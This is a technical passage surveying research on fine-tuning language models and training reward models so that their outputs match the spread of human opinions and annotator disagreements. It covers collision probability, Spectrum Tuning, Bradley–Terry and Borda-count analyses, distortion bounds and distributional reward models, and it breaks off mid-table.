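A model could lower its average distance from human answers by learning what Americans think in general and ignoring the group in the prompt. To check for this, Suh and colleagues prompted the model with one group and compared its answers with another group's. Among people, the distance between two groups' answers grows with the difference in their education. Unlike the model without fine-tuning, the fine-tuned model reproduced this pattern across six education levels, even though its training data included only two of them.

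### The choice of target and starting model

Suh and colleagues also used SubPOP to compare the three ways to encode votes in a language model. The evidence so far came mostly from classifiers. They trained Llama-2-7B on only the most popular answer to each question, on 50 or 100 copies of each question with answers in proportion to their vote shares, and on the vote shares themselves.

| Training target | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
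|---|---|---|
| None (prompted model) | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Most popular answer | 0.163 | 0.178 |
| 50 copies in proportion | 0.110 | 0.130 |
| 100 copies in proportion | 0.107 | 0.123 |
| Shares as probabilities | 0.106 | 0.121 |

Training on the most popular answer gave only about a seventh of the possible gain on OpinionQA. Training on the copies did almost as well as training on the shares, as expected, because their expected gradients are equal. The small gap may come from rounding and from the noise of training on separate answers. Copying multiplies the data to process by 50 or 100, so training on the shares takes less compute when a survey already reports them.

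Changing the loss made less difference than changing the target. In a separate test, Suh and colleagues trained directly on the Wasserstein distance instead of the KL divergence. On held-out questions, this gave about the same Wasserstein distance and a higher KL divergence. They kept KL because it does not need ordered options. Cross-entropy ignores the order of a scale, which is a weakness in principle but had little effect on the results in this test.

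Most developers start from a chat model that has already had preference training, which often reduces variety. Before fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B-chat was far from the human distributions, scoring 0.308 on OpinionQA, because it put most of its probability on a single answer letter. Fine-tuning brought its score to 0.109, almost the same as the 0.106 of the model without chat training. On the General Social Survey, the fine-tuned chat model was still clearly worse, at 0.148 against 0.121. Fine-tuning can apparently undo most of the concentration, but the improvement carries over less well to a different survey.

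### Collision probability as a measure of variety

The Wasserstein distance does not show whether a model's answers are too repetitive or too varied. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured this with the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are the same:

C(q) = Σ q(y)²

On the running item, two people drawn at random both choose A with probability 0.49 and both choose B with probability 0.09, so the collision probability is 0.58. A model that answers A 90% of the time has a collision probability of 0.82. Dividing the model's value by the human one gives a collision ratio of 1.41. A ratio above 1 means two of the model's answers match more often than two people's answers do. A model that splits its answers evenly has a collision probability of 0.50 and a ratio of 0.86, so its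 answers vary more than people's do.

A ratio of 1 does not guarantee that the shares are right. A model that reverses the human split, answering A 30% of the time and B 70% of the time, also has a collision probability of 0.58. Adjusting the temperature can produce this error. If a model gives A a probability of 0.4, sampling at a temperature of about 0.48 turns its 40/60 split into 30/70 and brings the ratio to 1. Skobelev and colleagues prove that no temperature can change how a model ranks the answers by probability, so adjusting it can correct the variety of the answers and still leave their shares wrong.

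The reverse inference is safe. If the distribution is right, the variety must be right too, and Skobelev and colleagues put a limit on how far apart the two can drift:

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(q‖p)

The proof treats each pair of answers as one draw, so the collision probability is the probability that the two answers in a draw match. The probability of any event differs between two distributions by at most their total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their shares. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to the square root of half the KL divergence. The divergence between pairs is twice the divergence between single answers, so the collision probabilities differ by at most the square root of the single-answer KL divergence.

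For the 90/10 model, the KL divergence is 0.154, which limits the gap to at most 0.39. The actual gap is 0.24. The limit is loose, but it goes to zero as the model's loss approaches its minimum. It also applies to whole texts and to partial similarity between them, but it soon becomes useless there. In the earlier example of 100-token answers, the total divergence of 0.5 allows a gap of up to 0.71, and a total above 1 allows any gap.

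### Why small samples distort variety

Several studies have found that language models' outputs are less varied than people's, and some researchers treat this as an inherent flaw. Skobelev and colleagues argue that supervised fine-tuning has no built-in tendency in either direction. They imagine fitting many models to different random samples of the same size. If b(y) is the average model's error on answer y, the expected gap in collision probability is

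E[C(p)] − C(q) = variance + Σ b(y)² + 2 Σ q(y) b(y)

The variance is the spread of the fitted models around their average, summed over the answers. Neither it nor the second term, the squared bias, can be negative, so both make models more repetitive. The last term, the alignment, is the only one that can make models too varied. It is positive when the average model gives too much probability to answers that people already favour, and negative when it gives them too little.

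Three simple cases on the running item show how the terms combine:

| Fitted models | Variance | Squared bias | Alignment | Expected collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each matches its own sample of ten votes | 0.042 | 0 | 0 | 0.622 |
| All give A 60% | 0 | 0.020 | −0.080 | 0.520 |
| All give A 85% | 0 | 0.045 | +0.120 | 0.745 |

In the first case, the models are right on average, but each one reproduces the random error in its own sample. One sample may split 9–1 and another 5–5, and because collision probability depends on squares, the lopsided samples raise it by more than the even ones lower it. The excess for a sample of n votes is 0.42/n, or 0.42 with one vote per item and 0.004 with a hundred. This formula applies to a model that learns each item separately. A neural network shares what it learns across items, so its variance may not follow the formula.

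In the other cases, the model has not moved far enough from where it started. A model that begins near an even split and sees only a few votes may stop at 60/40, which is too varied, while one that begins almost certain of A may stop at 85/15, which is too repetitive.

Skobelev and colleagues tested the decomposition on two artificial languages in which they knew every next-token probability. For each language, they trained 100 small models at each of 100 sample sizes. The models that started from random weights, with nearly flat probabilities, were too varied at the smallest sample sizes and too repetitive at most of the larger ones. Models that had first learned to favour 32 common tokens had a collision probability about 4.5 times the correct value with 500 training sequences, almost entirely because of variance. The starting point affected the error, but in both languages variance and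 squared bias usually mattered more.

### Fine-tuning on individual survey responses

To test the theory on human data, Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small chat models on three long-running surveys: the General Social Survey, the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies. Each training record was one respondent's answer to one question, with a prompt that described the respondent's age, sex, education and other attributes. The loss was ordinary cross-entropy. They then compared the model's collision probability with how often two people in the same demographic group gave the same answer. They included only groups with at least 60 answers to the question.

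The table shows the median collision ratio on the General Social Survey. The middle column shows the highest value at any training size, from 8 to 4.7 million examples.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Highest after fine-tuning | With all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 | 1.95 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 | 2.19 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.99 | 2.22 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 1.61 | 1.18 | 1.00 |

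Three of the models started much too repetitive on all three surveys. The smaller Qwen model started with about the right variety, which fell after a little fine-tuning and recovered with more data. Beyond roughly 3,000 examples, every model stayed within 10% of the human level on every survey. A developer with a few hundred answers could end up with a less varied model than the one they started with.

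The smaller Qwen model also shows the weakness of this measure. Before any fine-tuning, its ratio was close to 1, meaning its answers were about as varied as people's, but its median total variation distance from the human shares was at least 0.318. Fine-tuning on all the data reduced the median distances across the four models and three surveys from a range of 0.318–0.763 to 0.057–0.109.

These figures are much better than those from SubPOP, partly because the task was easier. The models answered questions they had trained on, and the human shares included the training respondents. The median distances rose to between 0.187 and 0.282 when the models were compared only with people whose answers were not used in training. The collision ratio for those people was between 1.03 and 1.08. Some of the increase in distance is noise, because this comparison included groups with as few as five answers.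 On a 70/30 item, the share among five people differs from the true share by 0.17 on average. Together the two studies suggest that a model can learn the shares for a question it has seen answered many times, and that predicting the shares for a new question is harder.

### Training on many kinds of variation

A developer may want a model that can match distributions in general, without fine-tuning it again for every survey. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, built a collection of more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources for this purpose. They trained models on some tasks and kept the others for testing. The tasks include records of how people's opinions and preferences differ, interchangeable texts such as poems in one format, and random draws from a known distribution.

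Each training sequence begins with a task description, followed by several examples in random order. For a survey, the examples might be one person's answers to a series of questions. The loss is cross-entropy on only the outputs, which in a survey are the answers, so the model does not learn to write the questions. For the first output, the model has no earlier outputs to use, so it does best by matching the distribution of the whole population. On later outputs, it can lower its loss by inferring from the earlier ones what this particular person or process tends to produce. Training makes a single pass over the data, which reduces the risk of memorising individual outputs.

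Sorensen and colleagues applied the method to pretrained versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, and compared the results with the original pretrained models and the developers' instruction-tuned versions. They tested the models on seven datasets that were not in the training data, with no examples in the prompt. They scored each model by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average KL divergence of the human and model distributions from their midpoint. It is zero for a perfect match and stays finite even when a model assigns zero probability to an answer. The table shows Gemma's results on five of the datasets.

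| Dataset | Spectrum Tuning | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality questionnaire | 0.083 | 0.126 | 0.347 |
| Book preferences | 0.051 | 0.063 | 0.328 |
| International opinion surveys | 0.077 | 0.094 | 0.270 |
| Political opinions | 0.149 | 0.147 | 0.436 |
| Draws from an urn | 0.021 | 0.071 | 0.185 |

Across the three models and seven datasets, Spectrum Tuning matched the target distributions better than the pretrained model in 10 comparisons, equally well in 10 and worse in one. The average divergence was 0.069, compared with 0.083 for the pretrained models and 0.228 for the instruction-tuned ones. The gain over pretraining is modest, and the largest improvements were on urn draws, which involve no human opinions. Instruction-tuned models did worse than pretrained ones in 20 of the 21 comparisons. (The exception was Llama on the urn draws.)

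The comparison understates one practical advantage of Spectrum Tuning, because Sorensen and colleagues rescaled each model's probabilities so that the valid answers summed to 1. Before rescaling, pretrained models gave valid answers only about half of the total probability, while models with Spectrum Tuning gave them more than 90%. Someone sampling from a pretrained model would have to discard many invalid answers.

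The kind of training data mattered as well as the format. When Sorensen and colleagues trained on 3,900 sequences of questions with single correct answers, the average divergence was 0.111, worse than with no further training. The same number of sequences from their own collection gave 0.086. With their full training set, the divergence was 0.069 whether they started from an instruction-tuned model or a pretrained one. This agrees with Suh and colleagues' result on familiar surveys and is encouraging for developers who have only a chat model's weights.

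### Fine-tuning and prompting on annotators' disagreements

The 2025 LeWiDi competition tested prompted and fine-tuned systems on the same disagreements between annotators. Teams predicted each item's soft label (the distribution of annotators' answers), and many also predicted each annotator's answer. Leonardelli and colleagues scored predictions of the sarcasm and paraphrase ratings by Wasserstein distance. For irony and entailment (whether one sentence follows from another), they summed the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares of each answer, which gives twice the total variation distance for a yes-or-no question. Lower scores are better on both measures.

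| System | Sarcasm | Irony | Paraphrase | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL (fine-tuned, with annotators' examples in the prompt) | 0.746 | 0.422 | 1.200 | 0.449 |
| Ignatev and colleagues (prompted GPT-4o) | 0.792 | 0.469 | 1.120 | 0.382 |
| twinhter (fine-tuned BERT) | 0.835 | 0.447 | 0.983 | 0.233 |
| Ruiz and colleagues (prompted Qwen3-32B) | 0.928 | 0.466 | 1.797 | 0.356 |
| Same distribution for every item | 1.170 | 0.518 | 3.231 | 0.595 |

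Opt-ICL, the overall winner, used both approaches. Its developers first trained a model on a collection of more than 40 datasets, similar to Spectrum Tuning's, and then fine-tuned it on each competition dataset. They also filled the prompt with examples of how each annotator had labelled other items. In their own tests, the dataset-specific fine-tuning was crucial for sarcasm, and the annotators' examples brought large gains on all the datasets. The first round of training helped only with irony.

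Ignatev and colleagues made the cleanest comparison, testing fine-tuning and prompting on the same data. On sarcasm, with 5,628 training items, a fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 0.797 and a prompted GPT-4o, a far larger model, scored 0.792 (lower is better). On paraphrases, with only 400 training items, fine-tuning did much worse than prompting, scoring 1.56 against 1.12. Fine-tuning does not necessarily need thousands of items, though. The twinhter system, built on the similarly small BERT, had the lowest paraphrase score of any team, although the test set of 50 items was too small to separate it statistically from the two leaders. Its developers gave the model each annotator's judgment as a separate record, along with information about the annotator and the annotator's written explanations.

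All three leading teams predicted each annotator's judgments, then combined the predictions into a soft label. How a system used information about the annotators seems to have mattered at least as much as whether it relied on prompts or fine-tuning.

Ignatev and colleagues found that prompted models often predicted unanimous agreement on items that looked simple but divided people. In one item, someone recalls the days when a silver rupee was a day's salary, and another user replies, "How old are you?" Most annotators, but not all, found the reply ironic.

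Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, tested whether more computation could make up for the lack of training. They asked Qwen3-32B to predict the distribution of ratings ten times for each item. Averaging the ten predictions reduced the distance on the sarcasm training data from 1.00 to 0.91. Having the same model grade the reasoning behind each prediction and keeping the top-graded one did not help (1.01), although a perfect choice among the ten would have reached 0.51. Picking the best of several answers works well in mathematics, where a flawed step is easier to identify, but sound reasoning about how people would disagree can support several different distributions.

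The scores also depend on the number of annotators per item, which is about five in the irony data. If the population splits 70/30 on an item, a system that predicts exactly 70/30 will still score about 0.35 on average against five votes, not far below the winner's 0.422. It can even lose to a system that predicts how those five votes happen to differ from the population. Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so a system could learn to predict these differences from individual annotators' habits. The competition does not show how well the systems would predict new annotators.

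### Listed options and open answers

Nearly all of these results come from multiple-choice questions, where human distributions are easier to match than on open-ended ones. Researchers could usually read a model's distribution directly from the probabilities it assigned to the answer letters. A model that matches the human distribution on these questions may still give the opinions in different proportions when it answers in full sentences.

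Spectrum Tuning helped much less on free text than on multiple-choice data. In a test where models predicted further outputs from earlier examples, it lowered the loss in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons. On free text, it improved on the pretrained model in only 4 of 33 comparisons and matched it in 28. The tuned models produced more variety when given only a description. On 22 tasks with many valid answers, the tuned Gemma model gave an average of 40.5 different valid answers in 100 attempts, compared with 6.2 for the better of the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions. Those tasks had no human distribution to match, so this result doesn't show whether the model gives answers in the same proportions as people.

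Skobelev and colleagues studied something closer to open-ended answers by using CodeNet, a collection of people's solutions to programming problems. Because two complete programs are almost never identical, they replaced exact matches with a similarity score between 0 and 1, based on how many edits would turn one program's structure into the other's, ignoring names and formatting. Before fine-tuning, the two Qwen models' programs were more varied than people's, with median ratios of 0.74 and 0.84, and the two Gemma models' programs were less varied, at 1.04 and 1.64. After fine-tuning on accepted solutions, all four ratios were between 0.92 and 1.00.

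The comparison has a serious weakness: it includes only programs that Python can parse. Before fine-tuning, Python could parse just 13.5% of the larger Qwen model's output, so that model's starting ratio describes a small and possibly unusual part of its output. The four models also used different sampling defaults, so comparisons between them are unreliable. Structural similarity measures variety, so it cannot show whether a model uses each approach to a problem as often as programmers do.

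### What a correct overall split can hide

Suppose a population has two groups of equal size. Everyone in the first group chooses A, and 40% of the second group does, so 70% choose A overall. A model that answers A 70% of the time for both groups matches the total but is off by 30 percentage points for each group. A model that swaps the two groups' rates also matches the total but is off by 60 points for each.

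Suh and colleagues guard against this by scoring each subpopulation separately, but their prompts give only one attribute at a time, so they do not test whether a model that is right about women and about Republicans is also right about Republican women. Skobelev and colleagues' survey prompts combine several attributes, but the models had trained on answers from most of those combinations.

A model can match the share of each answer in every group without producing a realistic set of individuals. Suppose 70% of a group answers yes to each of two questions, and the same people say yes to both. A model that answers each question separately, based on a description of the group, will say yes to both only 49% of the time (0.7²). It will score perfectly on every single-question measure, but anyone studying how the two opinions are related will find no connection. Skobelev and colleagues cite work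 by Bisbee and others that found a similar problem, in which simulated respondents reproduced overall survey results but not the variation between individuals or the relationships between variables.

Training on one person's answers in sequence, as in Spectrum Tuning, addresses this directly, but individuals remain hard to predict. Given up to 21 of a person's earlier answers to the World Values Survey, the tuned Gemma model predicted the next one correctly 42.6% of the time, compared with 42.1% for the pretrained model. On the irony data in the LeWiDi competition, most teams predicted the soft labels better than a baseline that used one distribution for every item. However, only the winner predicted individual annotators' labels significantly better than a baseline that always gave the most common label, with an error rate of 28.9% against 31.6%.

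## What pairwise comparisons and a single reward keep of a split

Reward models learn from choices between two responses, whereas supervised fine-tuning learns from the answers themselves. A reward model can represent a 70/30 split between two responses as the difference between their scores. With three or more responses, a single score for each often can't represent the split between every pair. The votes also may not show what people disagree about or how strongly.

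### The Bradley–Terry loss on seven votes to three

Let responses A and B state opposite views on the running item, and let each annotator prefer the response that states their own. The vote on the pair is then seven to three. The Bradley–Terry model converts the scores r(A) and r(B) into the probability that an annotator picks A, written P(A ≻ B):

P(A ≻ B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

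Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability of the actual votes. If Δ is the gap r(A) − r(B), the average loss over the ten votes is

L(Δ) = −0.7 log σ(Δ) − 0.3 log σ(−Δ)

This is the same cross-entropy as in supervised fine-tuning, with σ(Δ) as the probability of A. Its derivative is σ(Δ) − 0.7, which is zero when σ(Δ) = 0.7. The gap is then Δ = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

If the developer keeps only the majority's choice, the loss is −log σ(Δ). Its derivative, σ(Δ) − 1, is negative at every finite gap Δ, so further training always widens the gap.

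| Score gap | Implied share preferring A | Loss on all ten votes | Loss on the majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.85 | 70% | 0.611 | 0.357 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.949 | 0.049 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 1.802 | 0.002 |

The scores therefore preserve the split on a single pair if the training data contain all the votes. Like a soft label, though, the gap between the scores does not show whether the voters have firm views or waver. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a vote but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is or which instructions they followed.

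Adding a third response causes a different problem. There are now three pairs but only two independent score gaps, because the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. Suppose 40% of annotators rank the responses A, B, C, 30% rank them C, A, B, and 30% rank them B, C, A. Then 70% prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the best fit puts A 0.13 above B and B 0.13 above C. Even though the reward model was fitted to every vote, its implied shares are 53% for A over B, 53% for B over C and 57% for A over C, compared with actual shares of 70%, 70% and 40%.

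This can happen even if each person's own choices follow a Bradley–Terry model. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that a single Bradley–Terry model cannot in general represent a mixture of people who each follow a different one.

### Different populations with the same votes

Some information is missing from the votes themselves, so no reward model could recover it. The table shows two populations that rank three responses differently but vote identically on every pair.

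| | Half the people rank | The other half rank | Vote on every pair | Favourite response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | A, B, C | C, B, A | 50/50 | A for half, C for half |
| Population 2 | B, A, C | C, A, B | 50/50 | B for half, C for half |

A reward model gives all three responses the same score in both cases. Yet the obvious compromise, everyone's middle choice, is B in the first population and A in the second. A model meant to give each response as often as people name it as their favourite should never give B for the first population, but should give it half the time for the second. Collecting more anonymous votes on pairs would not distinguish the two populations, because the votes on each pair would still split 50/50.

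We could tell the two populations apart if we knew which votes came from the same person, because everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C in the first population, but prefers C to B in the second. Asking each person for their favourite of the three would also distinguish them.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove a more general version. They assume that a person's reward for a response is a weighted sum of known features, such as relevance and style, and that people differ in their weights. If half the population has weights w and the other half has −w, every comparison splits 50/50 whatever w is. Collecting one pairwise vote per person therefore cannot reveal the distribution of weights, however many people vote.

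The distribution of weights across people can be identified if each person picks a favourite from three responses, without a full ranking. Chidambaram and colleagues take this result from econometrics, where Fox and others proved it for models of consumer choice. It requires an unlimited number of people, enough variation in the features, weights that are independent of which responses a person sees, and a distribution of weights without very heavy tails.

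Many comparisons by one person can also reveal that person's weights, but the number needed grows with the number of features, and a realistic reward model has a very large number of features. It is an open question whether the three-response result holds for rewards that are not weighted sums.

### Sorting annotators into types

Chidambaram and colleagues also describe a training method, EM-DPO, that looks for hidden types of annotator. It combines DPO with expectation-maximisation, a standard way to fit a mixture of unknown groups. The developer picks a number of types and starts with one copy of the language model for each. Training then alternates between two steps:

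1. For each annotator, compute how probable all of their choices are under each copy, multiply by the current estimate of how common that type is, and rescale the results to sum to 1. If two types are equally common and an annotator's three choices each have probability 0.8 under one copy and 0.4 under the other, the products are 0.512 and 0.064 before the equal type shares. The annotator belongs to the first type with probability 0.89.
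2. Update the estimated share of each type, and train each copy with DPO on everyone's choices, weighted by these probabilities.

The result is a set of models and an estimate of the share of annotators of each type. When the types disagree on an item, these shares capture the split rather than any single model doing so.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the method on simulated annotators, each with one of three personalities. The second personality was the exact opposite of the first. Each annotator made a single choice among two or three phrases. The table shows how often the best-suited model for each personality ranked the phrases correctly.

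| Method | Personality 1 | Personality 2 | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate DPO models, types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |
| EM-DPO, choices among three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| EM-DPO, choices between two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Ordinary DPO | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |

Three-way choices helped with the two opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, though some of the gain may come from the extra information each choice provides. The results were still far below those with known types, so identifying the types was not easy, even though it is possible in principle.

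In a second test, simulated users from four countries each answered 32 poll questions, choosing answers at rates taken from real surveys. EM-DPO averaged 73.5% accuracy, compared with 73.0% for ordinary DPO, but EM-DPO separated preferred from rejected answers by wider margins. EM-DPO can get stuck in a poor solution, depending on how training starts.

### Pooled votes and the Borda count

Developers usually pool everyone's votes and train one reward model on them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such a model ranks responses by Borda count, a score from voting theory. A response's Borda count is its average share of the vote against the other responses.

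The reason is visible in the loss. Setting its derivative with respect to r(A) to zero gives

Σ σ(r(A) − r(y)) = Σ P(A ≻ y)

where both sums run over the other responses y. The left side is the total vote share that the model predicts for A, and the right side is the share that A actually received. The left side rises with A's score, so a response with a larger total must have a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited votes, equally many on each pair, and a reward model that can give any response any score.

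This can put the minority's answer first. Suppose the running item also has two poor responses, C and D. The seven annotators who favour A rank the responses A, B, C, D, and the three who favour B rank them B, C, D, A.

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| B | 30% | – | 100% | 100% | 77% |
| C | 30% | 0% | – | 100% | 43% |
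| D | 30% | 0% | 0% | – | 10% |

Seven in ten annotators prefer A to each of the alternatives, but B has a higher average win rate and therefore a higher score. The fitted scores imply that only 43% of people prefer A to B. Without D, A would have the higher average, 70% to B's 65%, so including D, which nobody likes, changes which answer scores higher.

The three dissenters can also cause this deliberately. If they think A is second best and rank it there, A's average is 90% and it wins easily. By ranking it last instead, they make B win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that a Borda count may give annotators this incentive to misreport.

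Shirali and colleagues show that DPO follows the same ranking, and that the ranking depends on how often each response appears in the comparisons. In one of their examples, with two equally common types of user, raising the third response's share of the comparisons from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. This happens with unlimited data, so it is not sampling error.

In another example, one third of users strongly prefer long summaries, one third strongly prefer short ones, and one third slightly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average satisfaction but the highest Borda count, with about 50.3% of the vote against either alternative.

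The summaries example shows that votes do not record how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, US government grants for low-income students. The information slightly annoys this majority and matters greatly to the low-income minority, but each person has one vote, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

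No algorithm can fix this in general from anonymous comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, for any method of turning such votes into scores, the scores for some population will not rank responses by average utility (how much people benefit from them). The rankings do agree if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response, which is plausible for careless mistakes but not for differences in values. A Borda count may sometimes be preferable, because average utility gives great weight to whoever feels most strongly, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

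*Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences* (2026) finds that the Borda rule still fails key tests of a good voting rule, even with a penalty for departing from the reference model.

### How much average satisfaction can be lost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much average utility a training method can lose. The method's distortion is the highest average utility that any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy that the method produces, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means that users may get only half the average utility they could have had.

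They assume that each user's utility for a response lies between 0 and 1, and that the user picks A over B with probability σ(s[u(A) − u(B)]). The number s is the same for everyone and sets how reliably choices follow utilities. They analyze one prompt at a time, with unlimited votes and a policy that can take any form.

If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

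(s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

once there are many candidate responses. This is about 1.08 for s = 1, 2.5 for s = 5 and 5.0 for s = 10.

The proof uses a population in which a minority's strong preference exactly offsets a majority's weak one. With s = 5, let about 20% of users have a utility of 1 for response A and 0 for everything else, while the other 80% have 0 for A and 0.1 for every other response. A user in the minority picks A over any alternative 99% of the time, and a user in the majority does so 38% of the time, so the overall vote is split 50/50. The other responses also split 50/50 among themselves, so the votes can't be used to distinguish A from the rest. But A's average utility is 0.199 and each alternative's is 0.080, a ratio of about 2.5. The minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's, but it moves the probability of a vote only about four times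 as far from 50%.

Standard training can do worse than this minimum. Gölz and colleagues show that, without a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the distortion of DPO and of PPO with a reward model grows at least in proportion to s and at most in proportion to its square. If the policy must stay near the reference model, the distortion can grow exponentially.

That happens when the comparisons and the reference model concentrate on different responses. Suppose most comparisons involve a popular response C. The scores of A and B then mainly reflect how each does against C, and the few votes between A and B have little effect. If the reference model almost never produces C, the policy has to choose between A and B using these scores, which are least reliable for that comparison.

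Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to both methods, achieves the lowest possible distortion. It uses the vote shares for each pair instead of a single score, and finds a policy that no other allowed policy would beat in an average vote. When preferences form a circle, it mixes responses. For the earlier circle of A, B and C, with no penalty, it gives A 40% of the time, B 20% and C 40%.

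On the running item, however, it would answer A every time, because A wins the vote. Low distortion means users are satisfied on average, which is a different goal from giving each answer in proportion to its support.

These are worst cases, and losses were milder in a small test on real ratings. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used people's ratings of four coffees, simulated one comparison per person, and measured the results on other ratings. For the worst-off group, Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28. Their method, which can serve different groups different mixtures of responses, reduced it to 1.08. The method requires information about each user's group memberships, both in training and in use.

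### Reward models on contested pairs

In theory, a reward model trained on every vote should give contested pairs small reward gaps and clear pairs large ones. Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2024 with reward models built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They trained some on majority labels and others on every annotator's vote, then evaluated them on 500 new pairs from each of two datasets.

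Training on all the votes reduced the gaps. On MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed, the average probability that the reward model gave to its preferred response fell from 0.79 to 0.67. But the gaps on contested pairs were similar to those on clear ones, so their size could not be used to identify contested pairs.

Zhang and colleagues measured this with the AUROC, which here is the chance that a contested pair has a smaller gap than an uncontested one. A random guess scores 0.5.

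| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all votes | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Skywork 27B | 0.494 | – |
| Nemotron 70B | 0.400 | – |

All the scores are slightly below chance, including those of two large reward models from other developers. This is consistent with the algebra, which concerns pairs in the training data. For a new pair, the model has to infer from the text whether people would disagree, and the three to five votes per training pair are a noisy measure of disagreement. A small gap is also ambiguous, because it can mean that people are split or that they see little difference between the responses.

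### Reward models with more than one number

One remedy is to predict a range of rewards for each response. In distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, the reward model outputs a mean m and a variance v. The probability that an annotator prefers A is

P(A ≻ B) = Φ((m(A) − m(B)) / √(v(A) + v(B)))

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. On the running item, the fraction inside Φ must be 0.52. A small difference in means with little variance fits the vote as well as a large difference with a lot of variance, so one pair cannot separate them.

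Comparisons with other responses can distinguish a response that splits annotators from one that everyone finds mediocre. If half of annotators love a response and half hate it, it gets about half the votes against both a good response and a bad one. A response that everyone finds mediocre loses nearly every vote against the good one and wins nearly every vote against the bad one. A second version of the method replaces the normal distribution with a probability for each of several fixed reward levels. Neither version can distinguish the two populations with identical votes, because both learn only from anonymous pairs.

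Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on a dataset in which some annotators judged which response was more helpful and others judged which was less harmful. The reward model's input did not include which question each annotator answered. When the mean-and-variance version was trained on the helpfulness votes alone, differences between responses explained 89% of the variance in rewards. The figure was 77% for the harmlessness votes alone and 53% for both together. The method detected that the data mixed two standards, but this test did not check its predictions against several people's votes on the same pair.

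Zhang and colleagues made that check and found that the original mean-and-variance model detected contested pairs slightly better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.549 and 0.573, but was much worse at predicting which response people preferred. They then changed the training to use ties and the strength of each preference, and to account for people judging similar responses similarly. This raised the AUROC modestly, to 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, with no loss of accuracy. A model that predicted the share of annotators giving each rating from 1 to 5 did somewhat better on HelpSteer2, reaching 0.648.

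*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) instead uses several reward models, with weights that sum to 1. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair, the total weight of the models that score A above B equals the share of annotators who prefer A. On the running item, models with a total weight of 0.7 would favour A and the rest would favour B.

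The models in the set are trained one at a time. The first learns the vote shares, and each later model learns the errors that remain, with new weights after each addition. In tests on three datasets of human votes and one of simulated votes, two to four models were enough to beat a single reward model that always favours the majority's choice.

That is an easy baseline to beat, because the single model is scored as if it predicted a unanimous vote. On a 70/30 pair, its squared error is 0.09, while an ordinary Bradley–Terry gap of 0.85 converts to a probability of about 0.70 and would have almost no error. Halpern and colleagues judge reward models only by how they order responses, because they expect the order to largely determine what a policy learns.

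Unlike one score per response, their set of models can hold several consistent rankings, and each model can be used to train its own policy. But calibration on pairs does not guarantee that the rankings are right. For the first of the two populations with identical votes, a model that ranks A, B, C and another that ranks C, B, A would together be perfectly calibrated. Two models with the second population's rankings would be too, but their policies would answer B half the time, although B is nobody's favourite in the first population. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that learning how often people like each response best would require rankings or choices among more than two responses.

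A more recent design, described in *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), makes no assumption about the shape of the reward distribution. A frozen language model encodes the prompt and response, and a small network turns random noise into a reward in ten steps. The network produces 32 rewards, each from new noise. These can form two separate clusters, which a normal distribution cannot represent.

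Wang and colleagues compared these samples with repeated human ratings from HelpSteer2, which range from 0 to 4. As a baseline, they predicted the dataset's overall distribution of ratings for every response. Lower values are better on all three measures.

| Rating and method | Wasserstein distance | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Sum of absolute differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, diffusion model | 0.804 | 0.215 | 0.907 |
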